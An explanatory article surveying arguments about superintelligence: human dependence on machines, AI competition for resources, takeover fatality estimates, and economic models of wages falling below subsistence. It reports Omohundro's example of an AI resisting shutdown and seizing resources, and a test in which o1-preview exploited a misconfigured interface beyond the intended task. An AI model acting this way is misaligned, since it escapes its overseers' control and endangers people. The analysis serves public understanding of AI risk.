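# Humans and machines after superintelligence: dependence, competition for resources, and human purpose

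## What superintelligence would change between people and machines

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. No such system exists yet, but the leading AI companies are openly working towards machines that could do anything a human can do, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask what such machines would mean for people. Much of the public argument is about whether the machines would attack, but a large part of the literature starts from the fact that employers, armies and governments have always needed human work. Sufficiently capable machines would end that need even if nobody, human or machine, wished people any harm.

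### Two thresholds

The usual definition of superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's from 2014, quoted by Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher and more concrete standard. By that standard, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem, and would finish perhaps ten times faster. The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology of 2010, so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first.

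Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold than superintelligence, is AI able to do all the work people can do, though writers use the term loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a family of related concepts and traces much of the apparent disagreement about arrival dates to differing definitions. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind define it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, defines it more strictly as a technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones that might appear. The arguments about wages concern a machine that meets Barnett's definition, since one that met only DeepMind's could take over a lot of office work without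 reducing demand for plumbers.

AGI in the strong sense is enough for those arguments, because an employer replaces a worker when a machine does the job adequately for less money. Taking control of the world from people who resist is harder, because the machines would have to outdo governments, armies and companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its essay *The Problem* therefore defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones.

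The two thresholds may lie close together. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software, and Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of instances as a single system, so a large number of human-level machines could together surpass any human organisation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated bid for power by the machines.

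As of December 2026, AI exceeds human level in some fields and falls short of it in others. Genewein and colleagues call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. AI systems have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They still can't do everything that people do for pay. Cost matters as much as ability. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend held, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI would therefore keep getting cheaper relative to a human worker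 even if it learned nothing new.

### Dependence, resources and being needed

Three questions run through the subject, and people often argue about one while thinking of another.

People and machines currently depend on each other. People rely on machines for food, power and medicine, and machines rely on people to build, fuel and repair them. The economy also relies on people as workers and buyers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US output, and labour's share at around 60% for more than a century. If machines could run the economy and build, fuel and repair themselves, they would no longer depend on people, who would still depend on them. The economist Anton Korinek, in a talk called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes the possible result as an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

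Who gets the resources? This covers land, energy, food and computing power, or the income that buys them.

Another question is whether anyone needs people, that is, whether a person's effort affects any result, including those in their own life.

Whether people have enough resources is a separate question from whether anyone needs their work. A rich retiree has plenty of resources although no employer needs her, while a serf has very little to live on even though his lord can't do without his work. The retiree also depends on people who don't depend on her, since she lives well only as long as courts uphold her ownership of her shares and other people keep working. Superintelligence might leave everyone similarly dependent and unneeded, whether or not they own assets that can support them.

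Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, also separates income from meaning, citing data from across countries. Life satisfaction rises strongly with income, but people in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to report that their lives have a purpose. Differences in religious belief appear to explain this gap. Higher income alone may therefore not give people a sense of purpose.

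Being needed is the hardest of these conditions to define. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as the point at which adding a large group of humans to the system no longer improves its results. They decided against it, partly because people would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. This gives people a real but limited role as customers, and they would need money to fill it.

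### Butler and Good

The worry that machines will surpass people is older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, proposed that machines evolve much as animals do, with human use taking the place of natural selection, and that people were therefore building their own successors. He thought people would eventually be to machines what "the horse and the dog" are to people.

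Butler expected this to be fairly comfortable. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make more of them. He thought this would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, a prospect he considered remote. Yet he then called for war to the death against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, but his reasoning about dependence still holds, because machines that are kind to people only out of need would have no reason to stay kind once the need ended.

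A century later the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, described a machine that could get round Butler's safeguard. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in a book excerpt on Bookmate).

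In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good expected that people would no longer have to work after superintelligence, and that the outcome would be utopia or extermination depending on how the machines handled the problem. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted that the main machines would design cheap robots, which would cause unemployment, and eliminate disease, which would cause overpopulation. The machines would then have to suggest political and economic remedies for these problems. His guess for the date was 1978.

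### The economics of replacement

Most people get their share of resources by working, so who gets resources depends largely on wages. The arguments rely mostly on a few economic ideas.

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of work, and in a competitive market it sets the wage. If one more baker adds $100 a day to a bakery's revenue after the cost of ingredients, competing bakeries will bid the baker's pay up to about $100 a day.

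Machines can raise or lower what an hour of human work adds. A better oven complements the baker because it makes an hour of baking more productive, while a robot that bakes unaided is a substitute. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) recounts an example from an economist at the meeting, in which horses met both kinds of technology. The stirrup made horses more useful, and their number rose. It rose again with the railway, even though trains replaced horses on long journeys, but fell after the car arrived. Two centuries of rising wages under automation show that most past machines were, on balance, more like the stirrup for human workers, but they don't show that the next one will be.

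Comparative advantage is the usual reply to this worry. A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up the least to make it, even if it is worse at making everything. Suppose a machine can make 10 loaves or 100 letters in an hour, and a person can make 1 loaf or 2 letters. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten letters for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only two. Both therefore gain if the person bakes and trades bread for letters.

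If machine time costs a dollar an hour and the machine needs a tenth of an hour to bake a loaf, the baker can earn at most ten cents for it, because no customer will pay more than the machine's price. Barnett points out that comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade but not how large the gain will be. Korinek (2024) agrees in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, noting that horses still have a comparative advantage over people, but this did little for them once the combustion engine arrived.

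A subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. If a day's food costs five dollars, the baker on ten cents an hour couldn't earn enough even by working all 24 hours. In an economy with only human workers, the subsistence wage acts as a floor, because when pay falls below it, workers die, labour becomes scarcer, and pay recovers. Barnett argues that if machines could replace the workers, the floor would instead be the cost of running the machine.

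A fixed factor is an input that investment cannot increase, such as land. Send twice as many farmhands into the same field and the harvest less than doubles, so each extra farmhand adds less than the one before. Korinek tells economic history as a series of changes in which input is scarce, and writes each era as an equation for total output, *Y*, with *A* for the level of technology:

- Before the Industrial Revolution, *Y* = *A* · *F*(*T*, *L*). Land (*T*) was fixed and technology barely moved, so population and labour (*L*) grew until the marginal product of labour had sunk to subsistence.
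- In the industrial age, *Y* = *A* · *F*(*K*, *L*). Capital (*K*), meaning tools, buildings and machinery, piled up faster than people did. Labour became the scarce input, and its average return rose about twentyfold in advanced countries.
- After AGI, *Y* = *A* · *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* stands for AI and robots.

The argument depends on adding labour and machines together in the last equation. This means one more unit of machine work does exactly what one more unit of human work does, so people are only as scarce as machines. The equation also no longer includes land. Barnett includes both land and energy, which is why he expects wages to fall below subsistence in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, leaves out fixed factors and lets compute (the computing power available to run AI, along with the energy it uses) grow without limit. In his model, wages stay positive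 and on average exceed those of the world before AGI, though no one can earn more than the cost of the compute that would do the same work.

In Restrepo's model, the labour share, which is the part of total income paid for human work, collapses even though wages don't. If total pay stays at 60 while total income grows from 100 to 1,000, the labour share drops from 60% to 6%, even if nobody takes a pay cut. Such a drop needn't make anyone poor, but people would be steering a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

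### The main views

Some of the main views about where this leads are compatible. Barnett expects wages to collapse, but in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off, because wages are only one source of income. Someone could accept both claims and still agree with Kulveit and colleagues that people who live on dividends and state payments have lost the leverage that protects those payments. Other writers doubt that the need for people would vanish. The economist Patrick Francois argues that even if machines were better at every task, people would keep the almost political job of managing them.

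| View | What it predicts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take the resources | Superintelligent machines take the land, energy and materials that people live on, and humanity probably dies out | The machines have goals that people did not intend, and are capable enough to overcome resistance |
| Wages fall below the cost of living | Competition from machines drives human pay under the subsistence wage | Machines can replace people in all work, and fixed factors such as land eventually outweigh technical progress |
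| People lose bargaining power | Human influence over the economy, culture and the state drains away step by step, possibly during a boom | Institutions serve people largely because they rely on human work and participation |
| People live on ownership and transfers | Wages collapse while living standards rise, through investments, pensions and public payments | Property rights and the willingness to share survive the end of the need for human work |
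| People stay needed | Some human work keeps its value, such as managing machines, caring for others or performing | Some decisions remain with people, or buyers go on wanting a human being for the job |
| Purpose is lost | People live in comfort and find that nothing they do matters | A sense of purpose depends on being useful |
| Purpose is remade | People find meaning in family, community, faith and pastimes | Those sources of meaning can do without paid work and without being necessary to the economy |

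## The view that superintelligent machines would take the resources people live on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with today's methods would use up the energy and matter that people need to live. They say it could do so without any ill will toward people. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond soon and forcefully.

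The argument starts from the claim that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares add that training produces machines that pursue goals tenaciously, and that such a machine would give up nothing for people's sake if it had no interest in them.

### Why indifference would be enough

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates the first claim with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would help, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so a robot that planned well would try to get both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks, if nothing in its goal counted against that. It would also resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it could not win games while unplugged.

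The same reasoning applies to a machine that proves theorems or makes paperclips. Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including acquiring resources. Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis is the related idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine wouldn't become kind just by becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on both ideas in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of their book's online supplement, where they describe the danger as "not malice, but indifference".

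The Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog* describes a simple formal model of this by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In the model, a highly capable agent nearly always tries to take resources even from regions that don't matter to its goal, provided it gains more than it uses up in extracting them. People living in such a region would affect the decision only by increasing the resources needed for extraction, for instance by fighting back, and a more capable agent would need fewer resources to overcome their resistance.

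The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the drive for resources is so general. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he supposes that an agent's desires are random and uses decision theory to work out which choices are then more likely to be rational. He finds that the agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and to keep its desires unchanged, but that the odds of it gathering resources are no better than even. Much depends on which choices are available to the agent. Resources are useful mostly for what they make possible later, so a model in which the agent acts only once leaves out the main reason to collect them. Training also doesn't pick an AI's goals at random, so those goals could be either safer or more dangerous than random desires.

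The second claim, made by MIRI, is that a company that trains its models to solve long, hard problems is also training them to pursue goals, because solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it feels anything. In the same sense, an AI "cares" about people if its behaviour takes their survival into account.

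Yudkowsky's main example, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), is a security test of OpenAI's model o1-preview. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a misconfigured control interface on the computer running the test. It used the interface to launch a new copy of the program with a command to print the hidden text, then read the text from the logs. Yudkowsky argues that training on difficult questions had rewarded the model for noticing errors, backing up and trying another route, and that these habits carried over to the test.

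This is good evidence of persistence, but weaker evidence that a machine would take the Sun. The evaluators had set the goal, and it was complete once the machine had the text. To use up a solar system, a machine would need a goal that it could always serve better with more energy. Yudkowsky expects such a goal because he thinks training produces messy goals with many parts, at least one of which will probably have no limit. He adds that an AI satisfied with very little could still build a successor that wasn't. He also argues that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and train another.

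The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems are not yet capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown, though Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) covers the last part of the argument, which is why a capable and indifferent machine would kill people. It quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares adds that the machine could burn plants and animals for energy, and that if it left them alone but enclosed the Sun, Earth would freeze. He also thinks the machine would have a reason to remove people in particular, because they had just built one superintelligence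 and might build a rival. He compares people to horses, which cars have replaced for work and which are still around because some people like having them.

### The price of sparing Earth

Leaving people alone would cost a superintelligence very little. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of 6.4 million metres at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere with area 4π*d*², so Earth's share is

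π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion.

People need much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. This is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The figure includes only the energy that bodies burn. Growing food in fields takes far more sunlight, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them.

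Optimists and pessimists both use these numbers. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* makes the optimistic case that human demands are small beside the energy of an advanced civilisation, that machines work best in a cold vacuum, and that AI therefore has no reason to compete with people for a wet planet.

Yudkowsky's essay argues against the inference that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight because it is such a small share of the Sun's output. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he would need a reason beyond being rich, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than the roughly two billion his fortune could pay for. Yudkowsky also doesn't think comparative advantage would let people buy the sunlight,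 because a superintelligence could probably get more out of it than people could offer in return.

Sparing Earth would also take some effort. A standard proposal for an advanced civilisation is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors surrounding a star. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so it would be hard to maintain a gap that always let sunlight reach Earth. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would overheat the planet unless the machine aimed it elsewhere. Even before it went into space, the machine might boil the oceans to cool its computers. It could avoid all this but might not bother, just as most people don't feed the nearest anthill even though the sugar would cost them almost nothing.

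### A very small amount of concern

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. He argues that if sparing people takes only a tiny share of the machines' resources, even very slight concern for people would be enough to save them.

In a reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. He expects most of that gain to come from speed. Industrial growth at the fastest possible rate would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect, and keeping Earth livable might slow the machines by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, a delay would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. But this happens over billions of years, and a month is less than a hundred-billionth of the universe's present age.

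Christiano observes that people would spend much more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, or about $100 a year, on many things, including the environment, strangers they mostly don't care about, and gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that a machine wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that made it. By the same reasoning, a very slight preference for people's absence could also decide whether a machine spares them.

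He still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions, but mostly for reasons other than indifference. He considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason. A few days' head start wouldn't matter to machine society as a whole, but it could win a war for one side, which might take resources from people to get it. Weak AIs might also kill people to secure a takeover that stronger ones could manage without killing anyone, and some AIs might have particular plans for Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

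Soares answered that his essay covered only an AI that is truly indifferent, and that he did not expect long wars over resources, because a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. He believes that making an AI care even slightly in the right way is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He wouldn't rule out "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer", or a zoo run by aliens who had bought copies of human minds. The two men disagree about the psychology of machines that don't yet exist, and neither relies on the claim that sparing people would use a lot of resources.

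### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the possible deaths in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. All his figures assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. MIRI's 90% also accounts for the chance of such a takeover, so his estimates can't be compared directly with it.

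He distinguishes three ways AIs might come to kill people. They might do it to take over or keep power, or afterwards as a side effect of industrial expansion. They might also actively want to kill people, or to alter them so much without their consent that it amounts to the same thing.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
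| Takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |
| Active wish to kill | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

On average, he expects about half of everyone alive to die. The 25% chance of extinction contributes 25 percentage points to that figure, and the other 75% of cases, in which he expects about 35% of people to die, add about 25 more.

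Industrial expansion is the largest item, and Greenblatt explains his estimate for it. He thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or from a deal with someone else who cares about human survival, such as an alien civilisation they expect to meet. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay, and rival AIs in an industrial race might be unable to risk one. An AI might also neglect to act on the motive, much as human organisations neglect tiny priorities that would be easy to meet. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance, or roughly 70%, that the AIs would have a motive and that it would be enough. Greenblatt raises this to about 75% because the motive might be large and some AIs might not want rapid growth at all.

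The answer depends heavily on the first number. One commenter on the notes accepted the basic reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the product to 12%, which means industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of people in almost nine out of ten takeovers. Nobody knows how to measure this chance in a system that doesn't exist, so Greenblatt's figures are most useful for showing which assumption matters most.

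Even if people survived, their lives might not look much like life today. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping them only as uploads, or digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth. An AI that devoted as little as possible to human survival could choose the option that used the fewest resources.

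### What slight concern would buy

Christiano's argument assumes that an AI that cared slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the AI would have many other uses for those resources.

Suppose it divides its resources among many projects, giving an amount *x*₁ to the first, *x*₂ to the second and so on, and that it attaches a weight *w* to each. If every extra unit is worth as much as the last, the total value of a plan is

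*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

The best plan then puts all resources into the project with the largest weight. If keeping people alive has even a slightly smaller weight, it gets nothing, just as an investor who wants only the highest return buys no bond that pays slightly less than an equally safe one.

If each project becomes less valuable per unit as it grows, the result can be very different. With the total

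*w*₁ log *x*₁ + *w*₂ log *x*₂ + *w*₃ log *x*₃ + …,

the best plan gives every project a share of resources equal to its share of the total weight. A project with a billionth of the weight gets a billionth of the resources, which might be enough for people to live on.

Human spending looks more like the second case, which is partly why Christiano's examples are persuasive. An AI might also be reluctant to destroy people, and so spare them without ranking them above its other uses for the land. Similarly, someone who would never pay to settle an empty valley might still refuse to bulldoze a village that was already there. Training on human writing might produce this reluctance, but it might equally produce something that resembles it only while the machine is weak.

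In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine's other preferences to distort any slight concern it has for people. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and a machine that liked people might similarly alter humans. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

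These examples show many bad ways to care about people without establishing that they are more likely than the good ones. A helper that pays attention to objections would avoid most of the bad ones, since people would object loudly to being altered. It is an open question whether the training that makes today's models responsive to objections would still work on a machine that no longer needed anyone's approval.

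### Survival on a small allotment

In ordinary competition, a weaker species or company can often survive by finding a niche or becoming too hard to remove. People could do neither against a mature superintelligence, so they would either lose at once or survive because the machine chose to spare them. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced machine civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A real fight is more likely while the machines are still weak. Greenblatt expects that more people would die in that case, because weaker AIs would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing them.

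Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks a likely outcome is that people live well on a sliver of the available resources, with no prospect of ever getting more. He argues that farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, but a mature superintelligence would get nothing out of people, so if it kept them at all, it would have no reason to treat them badly.

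Even a tiny share of the reachable universe could be enormous by present standards. Nesov cites an estimate of about four billion galaxies within reach. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, a trillionth of the total would be 400 million stars. However, machines that respected property among themselves might not recognise a human claim to any of it. Even if they did, people would have no say in what happened to the rest. Nesov expects the limit to matter eventually, because no human mind could grow to match the machines in charge and a small stock of energy runs out sooner.

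This outcome depends on the machines valuing people within a fairly narrow range. One commenter on Nesov's essay objected that humanity would die out if they valued people slightly less, and would have some real power if they valued people slightly more. The speed of industrial growth also matters, since rapid growth might use up the biosphere before the machines had provided for its inhabitants. Nesov accepts that an especially stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

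People who agree that superintelligent machines could keep humanity in comfortable confinement disagree about how bad that would be. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing machines that care slightly about people, call humanity's confinement to a terrarium a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could otherwise have filled the stars with life. One of Soares' critics replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspects that most people would change their minds if they thought about it longer.

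## The view that human wages would fall below the cost of living

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Barnett argued that even machines that obeyed the law and took nothing from anyone could leave people unable to earn a living, by doing the same work for less. He assumes that AGI can replace people in every task, that competition sets wages, and that some essential input, such as land, stays scarce.

### Barnett's argument

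Economists often describe an economy's output with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Barnett's version is

*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵃ · *K*ᵇ · *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *Y* is output, *A* the level of technology, *L* labour, *K* capital such as factories and roads, and *W* land. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling every input doubles output, just as two identical Earths would produce twice as much as one. But no amount of investment doubles the land. With *W* fixed, doubling only labour and capital multiplies output by 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, which is less than two.

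The wage is the marginal product of labour, so it comes from differentiating output with respect to *L*:

wage = ∂*Y*/∂*L* = *a* · *A* · *L*ᵃ⁻¹ · *K*ᵇ · *W*ᶜ.

Wages rise with better technology and more capital but fall with more labour, because *a* − 1 is negative. A machine that can do any human job counts as another worker, so deploying AGI on a large scale has the same effect on wages as an enormous increase in the workforce.

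Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, so labour receives 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%. The wage is then proportional to *A* · *L*⁻⁰·⁴ · *K*⁰·³. If labour and capital both grow 100-fold and technology does not change, the wage changes by a factor of 100⁻⁰·⁴ × 100⁰·³ = 100⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.63. If machine workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they need, so that labour grows 1,000-fold and capital only tenfold, the factor is 1,000⁻⁰·⁴ × 10⁰·³ = 10⁻⁰·⁹, or about 0.13.

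| Growth in labour | Growth in capital | Growth in output | New wage, as a share of the old | Rise in *A* that would keep the wage level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 63-fold | 63% | 1.6-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 126-fold | 13% | 8-fold |

Both economies boom while pay falls. If technology improved by 2% a year, it would take about 23 years to make up the first loss and about 105 to make up the second, though machines that did research might make this much faster.

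In this example, the fixed supply of land alone would lower wages very slowly. If labour and capital grew at the same rate, both would have to grow ten-billion-fold before the wage fell to a tenth of its old level. If capital didn't grow at all, a 316-fold increase in labour would be enough. A crash within a few decades would therefore have to come mostly from machine workers multiplying faster than the equipment they work with, and Barnett thinks this could happen. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge project.

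These figures measure the wage in goods generally. Measured in land, it falls much faster. In a Cobb-Douglas economy the wage is *aY*/*L* and the rent on a unit of land is *cY*/*W*, so

wage / rent = (*a*/*c*) · (*W*/*L*).

If labour grows 100-fold, an hour's work rents a hundredth as much land as before, regardless of changes in technology or capital. Food takes land, and the owner of a field could use it for computers instead. Barnett imagines so many machines bidding for land that a person's wages no longer buy enough to eat. Higher crop yields, or food that needs no fields, would lessen this effect by reducing the land needed to feed each person.

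Barnett doesn't expect wages to fall below the cost of living straight away. He thinks they could hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives, because AGI would also help to build factories and invent things. His long-run pessimism depends on invention eventually running out. Even 1% annual productivity growth, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, additional machines would still have to share the same land and energy, and nothing would offset the downward pressure on wages.

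That is a good reason to think wages can't rise forever, but a much weaker reason to expect them to fall this century, because progress could stay fast for a very long time before reaching any physical limit.

### Why the floor gives way

The cost of living sets a floor on wages only while a shortage of workers can push pay back up, and machines would remove that shortage. Suppose a person needs $5 a day to live, and a machine that does the same work costs $1 a day to build, power and repair. If all workers were human, a wage of $4 would shrink the workforce, as people starved or gave up looking for work, until pay rose again. With machines available to replace those people, pay would keep falling. At a wage of $4, each added machine would earn its owner a profit of $3 a day, so investors would keep adding machines until pay approached $1.

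Barnett expects machine workers to eventually cost less than human workers. People didn't evolve to work in a modern economy. They get tired, forget things and can't concentrate for long, so a machine without these limits would get more done with the same energy, even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

He guesses that human wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These estimates come from his judgement about how fast machines, capital and technology would grow, not from the equation. They allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and a period in which people don't trust machines to manage or govern. He also stresses that low wages need not mean starvation, because people could live on investments, government welfare or charity, unless they lost these through expropriation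 or violent revolution.

### Comparative advantage and the horse

Many economists reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that the law of comparative advantage strongly suggests "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform" alongside far more capable machines. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an economist's essay on the forum LessWrong, tests the idea with the example of a farm.

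A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight. A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs and the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. The farmer needs to plough 3 acres a day and can rent out any spare capacity for haulage.

Working alone, the tractor ploughs for three-fifths of the day and then hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. Through this gain from trade, the horse adds 10 ton-miles, twice what it could have hauled by itself.

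If haulage pays ten cents a ton-mile, specialising raises the value of the horse's day from 50 cents to $1. But if the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer is still better off getting rid of it.

The farmer might also buy more tractors. If that pushed the price of haulage down to five cents, the same horse doing the same ploughing would add only 50 cents. *What about the horses?* objects that economists who appeal to comparative advantage tend to assume a fixed number of workers, which is reasonable for people in the short run but not for engines or AI. *On comparative advantage and AGI* therefore finds no economic law that guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level.

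In a text from the early 1980s, reposted by Fabius Maximus (2015), the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. He predicted that human labour would lose its place as the most important input to production, much as tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of the horse. US unemployment seemed to support his prediction when it passed 10% in 1982, but it then fell and has mostly stayed far lower since.

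Horses also stayed in demand for decades after machines began to replace them. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did three years after the railway opened. Yet trains brought so much freight and so many passengers to stations that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Early tractors posed little threat to horses either, because they were huge and couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do this, but even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

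Tractors then replaced most of the horses and mules on US farms. Southeast AgNet (2026), citing census figures, reports that the number of these animals fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 4.1 million in 1954, while the number of tractors rose from 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Hay halved in price between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep and slowed their decline. But shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time didn't get similarly cheaper, and the economist writing on LessWrong concedes that AGI might lower the cost of human necessities much more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse. A reader of Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007) pointed out that horses can't retrain for many other jobs and don't protest when their owners send them to slaughter. *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds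 that people can use new technology to become more productive, and that they own the machines and will spend some of the proceeds on one another's services.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, accepts that a perfect and cheaper substitute would replace all human labour, but thinks the horse argument assumes that AI will become one. Demand for human work would reach zero, he notes, only if no spending paid for human labour anywhere in the supply chain. If AI took over activities that receive 85% of spending, and at least 30% of the remaining 15% paid for human labour, the labour share would be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

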